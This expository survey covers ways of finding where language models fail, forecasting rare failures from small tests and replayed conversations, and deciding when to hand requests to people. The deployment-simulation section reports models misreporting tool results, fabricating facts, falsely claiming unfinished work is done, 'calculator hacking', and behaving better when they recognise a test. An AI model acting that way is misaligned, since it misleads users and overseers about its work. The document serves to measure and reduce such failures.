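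The method needs the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on models of at most 14 billion parameters. They used a tenth of the combined questions, with marked answers, to choose which layer's activations to read. They also had to subtract the average activations of each broad type of question before computing angles. Without this step, the ranking of two-step questions for Llama was slightly worse than random.

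The evidence is weaker for whole topics, which a list of failure regions would need to cover. When the researchers scored categories such as national capitals instead of single facts, the scores had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy on held-out facts in only five of the ten languages. On two-step questions, the correlation was significant for Llama but not for OLMo or Qwen.

### Test suites and slices

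A tester can also start from a model's results, without a theory of why it fails. *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapts a method from software testing. CheckList is a grid of linguistic capabilities and test types, with software that quickly generates many examples. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment-detection program also used it to find new bugs, even though the program had already been tested extensively. But people still have to think of what to put in the grid.

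Slice discovery automates more of the search by using a program to look for slices with unusually many errors. A slice is a group of inputs that share a description. The program in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) combined columns of a table and found, for example, that a model did worse on married people in census records.

Questions in plain language have no such columns, so newer methods create them. *EvalTree* (2025) uses a language model to describe the capability that each benchmark question tests. It then groups similar descriptions into a tree, from broad capabilities to narrow ones, and measures accuracy at every branch. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) instead groups questions by which models fail them. This grouping predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.88 on 2,664 tasks and 18 models. However, such a group is only useful as a warning if we can tell whether a new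 question belongs to it before any model has answered.

### A search loop, step by step

Slices can only reveal weaknesses that an existing set of questions covers. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) had a language model write new questions and use the results to decide where to look next. A search for weak spots in a model's knowledge of history goes as follows.

1. GPT-4 proposes five topics.
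2. The program drops obscure ones, keeping topics whose Wikipedia article has had at least 500,000 views.
3. GPT-4 reads relevant Wikipedia articles and writes 50 questions with answers on each remaining topic.
4. The model under test answers the questions without seeing the articles.
5. The program adds each topic and the model's accuracy to a running record. After one round this might show 90% on important events of the Second World War and 70% on the history of science.
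6. GPT-4 reads the record and proposes five more topics that it expects to be harder. The program repeats steps 2 to 6 until it has completed eight rounds.
7. The program scores every topic using the results of many models, picks the best one, and has GPT-4 write a larger set of questions on it.

A topic scores well in the last step if even the best model makes many errors on it, the models' accuracies are far apart, and older benchmarks would not have predicted the models' ranking. A full run costs about $15.

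In economics, the search found Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. Google's Gemini Pro had an average rank of 6 among the tested models on existing economics benchmarks but ranked 16th on this topic. With the feedback in steps 5 and 6, the best model's error rate on the chosen history questions was 44.0%, compared with 25.7% when GPT-4 was prompted to list difficult topics without feedback. In science, the rates were 47.5% and 14.4%.

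Human checkers found that about 5% of the answers in the answer key were wrong, and 7.2% of those in science. At the science rate, a model that answered every question correctly would be marked wrong on three or four out of 50, so an apparent weakness of that size may come from errors in the key. The program is also limited to topics that GPT-4 proposes.

### Later searches

*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) replaces the proposed topics with passages from a large collection of text. When the model gets a question wrong, the search next tests passages similar to the one behind that question. This finds many errors with relatively few questions, but a search that only followed errors could use all its questions around the first weakness it found.

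*ProbeLLM* divides its effort between trying new topics and varying questions that have already caused failures. To choose which earlier question $v$ to build on next, it adds a bonus for neglected questions to the observed failure rate:

$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{\text{failures}}{N_v} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_v}}$$

$N_v$ is the number of new questions already built on $v$, $N$ is the number built on the question that $v$ came from, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. With $N = 20$ and $\beta = 1$, a question with 4 failures in 10 tries scores 0.95 and one with no failures in 2 tries scores 1.22, so the search returns to the second.

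The 12 tested models failed on 31% to 90% of the questions the search generated, depending on the model and the starting benchmark. Because the search looks for failures, these rates are a poor estimate of how often a user would encounter one.

*ProbeLLM* then groups the failures. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it found 10 groups, compared with 4 among the model's failures on existing benchmarks. In the five models the paper reports figures for, 32% to 51% of the failures fitted no group. Some of these may be isolated mistakes, and others may belong to weaknesses for which the search found too few examples.

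### When chance looks like a weakness

Any search that examines many slices will find some that look bad by luck. Suppose a model errs on 5% of inputs, with no failure regions at all, and a tester tries 500 slices with 20 examples each. The chance that a given slice contains 4 or more errors is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{20}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{20-k} \approx 0.016$$

Over 500 slices, that gives about 8 on average. Each has an error rate of at least 20%, four times the overall rate, and a person or a language model could probably think of a plausible explanation for every one.

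The remedy is to test each flagged slice on fresh examples. If the tester draws 20 new examples for each of the 8 slices and again requires at least 4 errors, an average of only 0.13 slices will meet that threshold. A real failure region with a 30% error rate would meet it in both rounds about 80% of the time.

The tester could instead keep the original examples and require stronger evidence. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of slices, which here means requiring at least 7 errors out of 20. A region with a 30% error rate would meet that threshold only 39% of the time. Using fresh examples is better in this case, because the second round takes only about 160 more.

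Neither method finds weaknesses that the first round misses. A slice with a 15% error rate, three times the average, has only about a 35% chance of producing at least 4 errors in a sample of 20.

Subgroup searches for simpler classifiers already take these precautions. *SubROC* (2025) finds candidate subgroups in one half of the data and tests them on the other half. It compares each candidate with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance, then corrects for the number of candidates. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) treats slice-finding methods as sources of candidates, and says testers must validate those candidates separately if the model's errors were used in finding them.

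*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for AI agents' failures and tests whether they recur. When an agent fails a task, a language model proposes a cause, such as stopping before saving the required file. The program then writes "sibling" tasks that keep the supposed trigger but change the subject, data or file format, and checks whether the agent makes the same mistake.

| Outcome for the proposed cause | Number |
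|---|---|
| Mistake recurred in at least two thirds of siblings | 20 |
| Mistake recurred in fewer | 26 |
| Mistake recurred in none | 48 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

About half of the 94 causes that had a proper test did not recur at all. The 20 successes also need careful reading, because a sibling counts if the mistake appears in any one of several attempts. With three attempts at each of three siblings, a mistake that the agent makes in 30% of attempts would reach the two-thirds threshold in about 73% of tests.

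The tests were often faulty. In 1,451 rounds of task creation, automatic checks rejected 349 candidates and a reviewing model rejected another 638. The most common problem the reviewing model found was that an agent could get credit through a shortcut without doing the work. Without such checks, a search would report many faults in its tests as weaknesses of the agent.

### What a usable map would need

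A map of a model's failures can help someone decide whether to give it a task only if they can tell beforehand which region the task falls in. *AutoBencher* describes regions by topic, such as Fordism, which a user can recognise from the question. *ProbeLLM* and *ProbeAgent* group failures partly or wholly by the mistake the model made. A category such as "Plans the action but never carries it out" helps a developer fix an agent, but a user can't tell from a task whether that failure will happen.

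A clear description can also be wrong. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of slices of images, points out that many images in a slice may fit a description even though the model does not do badly on all images of that kind. In Huang and colleagues' study, two human judges accepted 90.0% of the descriptions that *ProbeAgent* assigned to failures, but also about one in six of the similar descriptions that belonged to other groups.

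The map would need to be confirmed on new data. *AutoBencher* can do this by writing more questions on its chosen topic, and *ProbeAgent* can use its siblings, though it ran out of budget before testing half of the proposed causes. *ProbeAgent* also ended with small groups, sorting 1,244 failures into 565 groups, an average of 2.2 each. Only 27 groups contained failures from more than one combination of model and agent software.

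A map of failures must also stay accurate after the model is updated, and there is little evidence on whether maps do. *ProbeLLM* traced failures across generations of the GPT and Mistral models. Some weaknesses persisted in altered form, while others narrowed to specialised subjects such as fine details of atomic spectra. *ProbeAgent* found 35 groups of failures in GLM-5 and only 6 in its successor, GLM-5.2, but it searched each version separately and collected far fewer failures from the newer one.

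A map of failure regions should come with an estimate of how many failures it misses. One could collect errors from a random sample of ordinary requests and count how many fall inside the mapped regions. If only 30 of 100 do, the map covers less than a third of the errors users encounter. This method works poorly for rare regions, which a random sample will usually miss.

One could estimate how many failure regions remain undiscovered with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one search finds 20 regions, a second finds 25, and 10 are the same. The second search found half of the first one's regions, so it probably found about half of all regions, which puts the total near 50. Together the searches found 35, leaving about 15 undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that all regions are equally easy to find. If both searches use similar language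 models to propose questions, they will tend to miss the same regions, and the estimate will be too low.

*ProbeLLM* reports that it finds most of the failure modes that existing benchmarks reveal. That comparison can't be used to estimate how many failure modes the search misses, because its starting questions come from the same benchmarks. *AutoBencher* currently rewards topics for being difficult and surprising, regardless of how much of the subject remains unsearched. Li and colleagues name coverage as a possible goal for later versions.

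## Forecasting how often a model will fail in use

A company that adopts a model needs to know how many failures to expect, and even a complete map of the model's failure regions would not give that number. For common failures, the company can test the model on a random sample of its own requests. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the estimated error rate on similar requests is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. Forecasting is difficult when failures are so rare that the sample contains none.

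### What a clean test can show

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of requests. The chance that $n$ independent tests all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all $n$ tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If the model fails one of the $n$ tests, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

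The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. It also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use and that the tester notices every failure. A thousand questions written by the developer's staff can't put a bound on the failure rate for customers' requests. Running the same 1,000 requests ten times doesn't count as 10,000 tests either, because the repeats can't reveal failures on requests outside the set.

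### Limits known from safety-critical software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system required to have a failure probability of at most $10^{-9}$ over ten hours. A system exactly at that limit runs for an average of $10^{10}$ hours between failures. Seeing one failure would take an average of about 1.1 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

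Some engineers hoped to save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, a few fixes had reduced the failure probability per input from 0.98 to below 0.001. For a program that handles ten inputs a second, the flight requirement is about $3 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet that requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

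Systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly are an exception. If a system handles one input a day and testers can run ten a second, the same requirement takes about 1.3 years to test. Language models are closer to this case, because a developer can run many requests at once. But Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. A language model's longer answers may also need an expert to check them.

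Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system will run for another $t$ hours after $t_0$ clean ones is

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

So after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is one half. The same reasoning applies approximately to requests. After 1,000 requests without a failure, the chance that the next million will also be free of failures is about 0.1%.

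An observer who already has good reasons to trust the system can be more confident, but most of that confidence then comes from those reasons and not from the test. A developer's past record can be one such reason, but it provides only limited support. If $n$ earlier products all met their reliability targets, an observer who started with no opinion would give the next one a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of meeting its target, which is 6/7 after five successes. The calculation also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

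Fixing bugs brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them helps less. In one command-and-control system, the average time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold while total testing time rose 11.7-fold.

Mechanical engineers can avoid some of this testing by putting a part under more stress than it will meet in service. Software usually has no equivalent, because its failures come from particular combinations of inputs rather than from too much of a measurable load. A tester therefore learns little from a pass or a fail on one input about how close the program came to failing.

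### Extrapolating from near misses

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so the chance that an answer shows some unwanted behaviour measures how close the model is to failing on that query. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability, $p$, and uses the highest values of $p$ in a small test to forecast the highest value in a much larger set of queries.

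The method works as follows.

1. Measure $p$ for each of a few hundred or a thousand test queries. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, the model's token probabilities give $p$ directly. Otherwise, the tester samples many answers to each query and counts.
2. Convert each $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, record the share $S$ of test queries that score at least as high.
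4. Fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, to these ten points.
5. Extend the line to the share $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of queries expected in use. The forecast for the highest score is then $-(\ln n + b)/a$.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extreme events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the far end of this plot is nearly straight.

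If the line passes through the first two rows of this table, each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds about 0.41 to the score.

| Share of queries at or above this level | Score $\psi$ | Elicitation probability $p$ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.93 | 0.001 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.53 | 0.010 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.12 | 0.046 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.72 | 0.129 | Forecast |

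A tester who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 such queries would probably see no failures. Yet the forecast is that 100,000 queries will include a query on which about one in eight of the model's answers fails.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models, using up to 100,000 machine-written queries per topic. Some of the queries were requests for dangerous information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of these misuse cases. Across all the test sizes they tried, some as small as 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close.

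Across all settings, the forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one power of ten, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. These large misses were mostly on tiny probabilities, since the average difference between the forecast and the true probability was below 0.02. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten.

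A forecast of the worst query is not yet a forecast of how often the model will fail. For that, Jones and colleagues also predicted what share of queries would have an elicitation probability above a chosen level, using tests in which too few queries had reached that level to measure the share directly. The typical error was a factor of about six, compared with several thousand for the bell curve. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of $n$ queries once:

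$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

In this formula, many small risks can add up to a large one. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Most of these experiments used the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same answer. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 queries per topic, Jones and colleagues sampled answers and counted any that contained a key piece of the dangerous information. In some cases, the highest probability of such an answer was below one half in the test but above one half in the larger set. The method correctly forecast this rise 75% of the time.

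### Measuring small probabilities cheaply

Sampling is an expensive way to measure very small probabilities. If a query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, then 500 samples have a 95% chance of containing no failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They alter a copy of the model so that it produces harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $k$ sampled answers and $h(x_i)$ is 1 when the answer is harmful and 0 when it isn't, the estimate is

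$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{model}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{copy}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce each of them. Each harmful answer then counts as one thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 0.05 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs the model's weights, so only the developer can use it on a closed model.

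The same study shows that testing one answer per query can miss many failures. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, always choosing the most probable token. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift a query's probability of producing a harmful answer by several powers of ten. A tester therefore has to measure many queries, including different wordings of the same request, before extrapolating.

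### When the extrapolation is too high or too low

A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. When Jones and colleagues forecast misuse, the straight-line method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve's.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, explain mathematically why the forecast tends to be too high. For deployments up to 10,000 times as large as the test, a line fitted to the ten highest scores overshoots on average even if the scores follow the assumed pattern exactly. The overshoot grows if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and shrinks if they become rare more slowly.

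Even when its forecast fits the test data well, the method can badly underestimate failures if the test set misses a failure region, such as a rare type of request on which the model often fails. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary requests and give no sign of the missing type. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, the dangerous type made up 0.15% of tasks. A test of 100 tasks has an 86% chance of missing it, while a deployment of 2,000 tasks has a 95% chance of including it at least once.

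Their remedy is to train the model so that its failures become easier to extrapolate. They split a pool of tasks at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, fit the line to the test set, and compare its forecasts $\hat Q_j$ with the actual highest scores $Y_j$ in the deployment set. Training then reduces the loss

$$L = \sum_j w_j\,(\hat Q_j - Y_j)^2$$

where the weights $w_j$ give equal importance to each tenfold increase in deployment size. Used alone, this loss often made models predictable by making them worse, since raising the actual failure scores is an easy way to match a forecast that is too high. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any change that would raise a task's risk, and they add a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour.

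The first experiment tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model that had to keep a one-word password secret. Training with the new loss made the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt about 60 times smaller, so the error itself was about 8 times smaller. Ordinary training against leaking the password made the model about equally safe, but it reduced the squared error less than 20-fold and changed the model's other behaviour far more. In a second experiment, where an agent had to avoid traps on a small grid, the new loss improved the forecast 14-fold and ordinary training improved it 15-fold. The new loss did better only after a further correction to the forecast itself.

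The results are a proof of concept. A short trial with an 8-billion-parameter model showed a smaller improvement, and the researchers designed the rare failures themselves. The training pools also contained the same type of dangerous task as the final test, so the experiments don't show that a model becomes predictable on types of request missing from those pools. In a million real chat conversations, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the distribution of high scores had very different shapes for different measures, such as reply length and toxicity, so a straight line that fits one kind of failure may not fit another.

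### Replaying real conversations

All of these forecasts assume that the test requests resemble real ones. OpenAI tried to meet this condition by testing new models on conversations people had already had with older ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called Deployment Simulation, in five steps.

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
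2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix a set of instructions for detecting each kind of misbehaviour, have a model apply them to the replies, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

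A random sample of past messages automatically contains each type of request in its usual proportion, so nobody has to estimate those shares separately.

Replaying conversations also reduces a distortion in many safety tests, which is that models can often recognise a test and may behave better when they do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether various conversations were tests, it said yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of the examples in each group of conventional tests.

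The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, all "Thinking" versions that reason before answering. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, and nine concerned misleading or uncooperative behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

None of the 20 categories covers ordinary mistakes, such as false statements that the model gives no sign of doubting. The "fabricated facts" category counts only statements that the model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that they're false. The method could in principle forecast the rate of ordinary mistakes too, but it would need a grader that could recognise them.

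### How accurate the forecasts were

The study compared a total of 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with the rates observed in use, and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because a forecast can score well just by reusing the old rates. Some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others, and their rates often change little between versions. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes GPT-5.4 behaves exactly like GPT-5.2. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

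The study's main preregistered hypothesis, recorded publicly in advance, was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than an assumption of no change. The results did not support it. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse ($p = 0.66$). The scoring rule gives most weight to common kinds of misbehaviour, so a few categories largely decided the result.

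| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work is finished | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that misreporting of tool results would triple, which no one could have learned from the old rate. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they became more common.

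The forecasts did better where behaviour changed a lot. The simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. But a developer can't use this pattern to decide when to trust the simulation, because nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot.

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used for release decisions. These are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and they cover nine of the harmful-content categories. Across three releases, rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, which the prompts never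 elicited from any model and so could not show a change in. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results come from the April forecasts, with corrections to two errors in the comparison figures. The March forecasts were not significantly better than either the old rates ($p = 0.64$) or the difficult prompts ($p = 0.13$).

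### The calculator error and what caused it

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a fall of about 85% from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled.

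Calculator hacking is also the method's main success at finding new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automatic search later found it in a simulation of that model's release. This is only one example, and the behaviour is fairly common.

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to messages from its own real conversations. Let $r_{\text{old}}$ be its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, $r_{\text{own}}$ its simulated rate on its own, and $r_{\text{use}}$ its actual rate. The full error is then the product of two parts:

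$$\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{use}}} = \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{own}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{own}}}{r_{\text{use}}}$$

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of changed inputs, because only the conversations differ. The second measures how far the simulated environment departs from the real one, because the model and the type of conversation are the same. The two effects can partly cancel. If changed inputs raise the rate by half and the simulated environment cuts it by half, the forecast is only 25% too low, though either effect alone would put it off by 50%.

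Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model on different software from the version used for customers, which they have since corrected. Until a later release confirms the improvement, a developer who sees an alarming forecast can't be sure whether the new model or the simulation is responsible. OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional large errors create this doubt.

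Tools make a realistic test environment harder to build. A model that edits files or searches the web depends on things that have changed since the original conversation, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. For coding work inside OpenAI, the researchers had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real run out of a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitating model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only connections to other services. The figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected if the two runs were indistinguishable.

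### Public conversations and very rare failures

Only the developer has recent private conversations, so outsiders need another source. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to its release. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Simulations with the public conversations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use these conversations to tell common problems from rare ones, but not to detect a modest change between versions.

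An organisation that keeps its past requests is better placed than an auditor to forecast how often a new model will fail. Before switching, it could run a sample of those requests through the new model and have staff mark the answers. This would cover ordinary mistakes as well as misbehaviour, using requests from the organisation's own work rather than from ChatGPT users in general.

The number of conversations replayed still limits how rare a failure can be and be reliably detected. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 replies, a sample of 200,000 contains two cases on average, and about one sample in seven contains none. OpenAI states that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million.

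For such failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and then correcting for the imbalance, much as importance sampling does with answers. Researchers could also extrapolate from near misses in replayed conversations, whose queries would be more realistic than the machine-written ones that Jones and colleagues used. Both techniques rely on old conversations, so neither would help with failures that arise only when people use a new model for things they never asked of the old one.

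## Deciding when to answer and when to hand over

A company that knows roughly how often a model will fail still has to decide, request by request, whether to use the model's answer or pass the request to a person. Statisticians call this selective prediction. The right choice depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and how bad an error would be compared with a handover.

### The cost threshold

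Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for pattern-recognition systems, and the same reasoning applies to language models. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is right, $C_e$ the cost of an error and $C_h$ the cost of a handover. If a right answer costs nothing, using the model's answer costs $(1-p)\,C_e$ on average. The model should therefore answer when

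$$(1-p)\,C_e < C_h \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{C_h}{C_e}$$

If an error carries a loss of 50 and a handover a loss of 1, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above $1 - 1/50$, or 98%. At 99%, answering has an expected loss of 0.5, so the model should answer. At 97% the expected loss is 1.5, so it should hand over. If an error carried a loss of only 5, the threshold would be 80%. The benchmark scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose creates the same kind of threshold, at confidence $t$, by penalizing errors by $t/(1-t)$.

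The cost of a handover should include the mistakes of whoever takes over. If an expert's time costs 1, a mistake costs 50, and the expert is wrong on 1% of cases, a handover costs $1 + 0.01 \times 50 = 1.5$, and the confidence threshold for answering falls to 97%.

Many organisations can't put a price on an error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, analysed two other ways to state the goal. An organisation can set a maximum error rate for accepted answers and answer as many requests as possible within it. Or it can fix the answer rate, perhaps because staff can review only 20% of requests, and minimise errors. They proved that the best strategy is always to accept the answers with the lowest risk of error, up to some threshold. Each point on an accuracy-rejection curve corresponds to one such threshold.

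The cost rule needs a more accurate confidence score than these alternatives do. A score that ranks the answers correctly is enough to meet a target error rate or answer rate, because the organisation can find the threshold from marked examples. The cost rule fixes the threshold in advance, so each confidence has to fall on the correct side of it. Errors that don't move a confidence across the threshold do no harm. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

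### Errors at the top of the confidence scale

When errors have a high cost, the threshold lies near the top of the scale, where a small miscalibration can greatly increase the total cost. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 99% confidence, but only 93% are right. With the costs above, the rule accepts all of them, for an expected 10 errors and a cost of 500. The actual 70 errors cost 3,500. Handing over all 1,000 requests would have cost 1,000.

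Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, can easily miss this problem. If these answers were a tenth of the total, they would add only $0.1 \times 0.06 = 0.006$ to it. Checking the top of the scale directly takes many marked answers. By the rule of three, the company would need about 150 answers above the threshold with no errors to be 95% sure that the error rate there is below 2%.

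Models can be overconfident at the top of the confidence scale, since the leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested answered too readily when errors carried a high penalty.

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. They proposed separate thresholds for different classes and reported better results on remote-sensing images. A company could similarly require a higher stated confidence before its model answers on topics where it has found the model to be overconfident.

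No threshold can make up for poor discrimination between right and wrong answers. Yona and colleagues compared leading models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most models answered nearly everything and made many errors. The models that made fewer errors among the answers they gave declined many more questions, including some they could have answered correctly. No model combined high accuracy with few errors.

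### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses marked examples to set a threshold, instead of trusting the model's confidence. Split conformal prediction, the commonly used version, works as follows for multiple-choice questions with a 10% error target.

1. Take 99 questions with known answers that played no part in building the system.
2. Give each question a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model gave the correct option little probability.
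3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. With $n$ examples and an error target of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is $100 \times 0.9$, the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new question, score every option in the same way and keep those at or below the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the procedure keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. When a model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the first two remain. When it gives one option a probability of 0.93, only that option remains. A system could answer when a single option remains and hand over all other questions.

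The remaining options include the right answer at least 90% of the time if the new question is exchangeable with the old ones. This means that all orderings of the 100 questions are equally likely, as they are when the questions are all drawn at random from the same source. The correct option's score on the new question is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is at or below the threshold and the procedure keeps the correct option.

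This argument doesn't assume that the model is accurate or well calibrated. A poor model gets the same guarantee, but with more options left in its sets. If no two scores are equal, the guarantee also has an upper limit, which *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) states together with the lower one:

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

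Stricter error targets need more examples, at least 49 for a target of 2% and at least 999 for 0.1%. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of examples, so with one particular set of 99, the true rate may well be below 90%, though it will typically be within about three percentage points of it.

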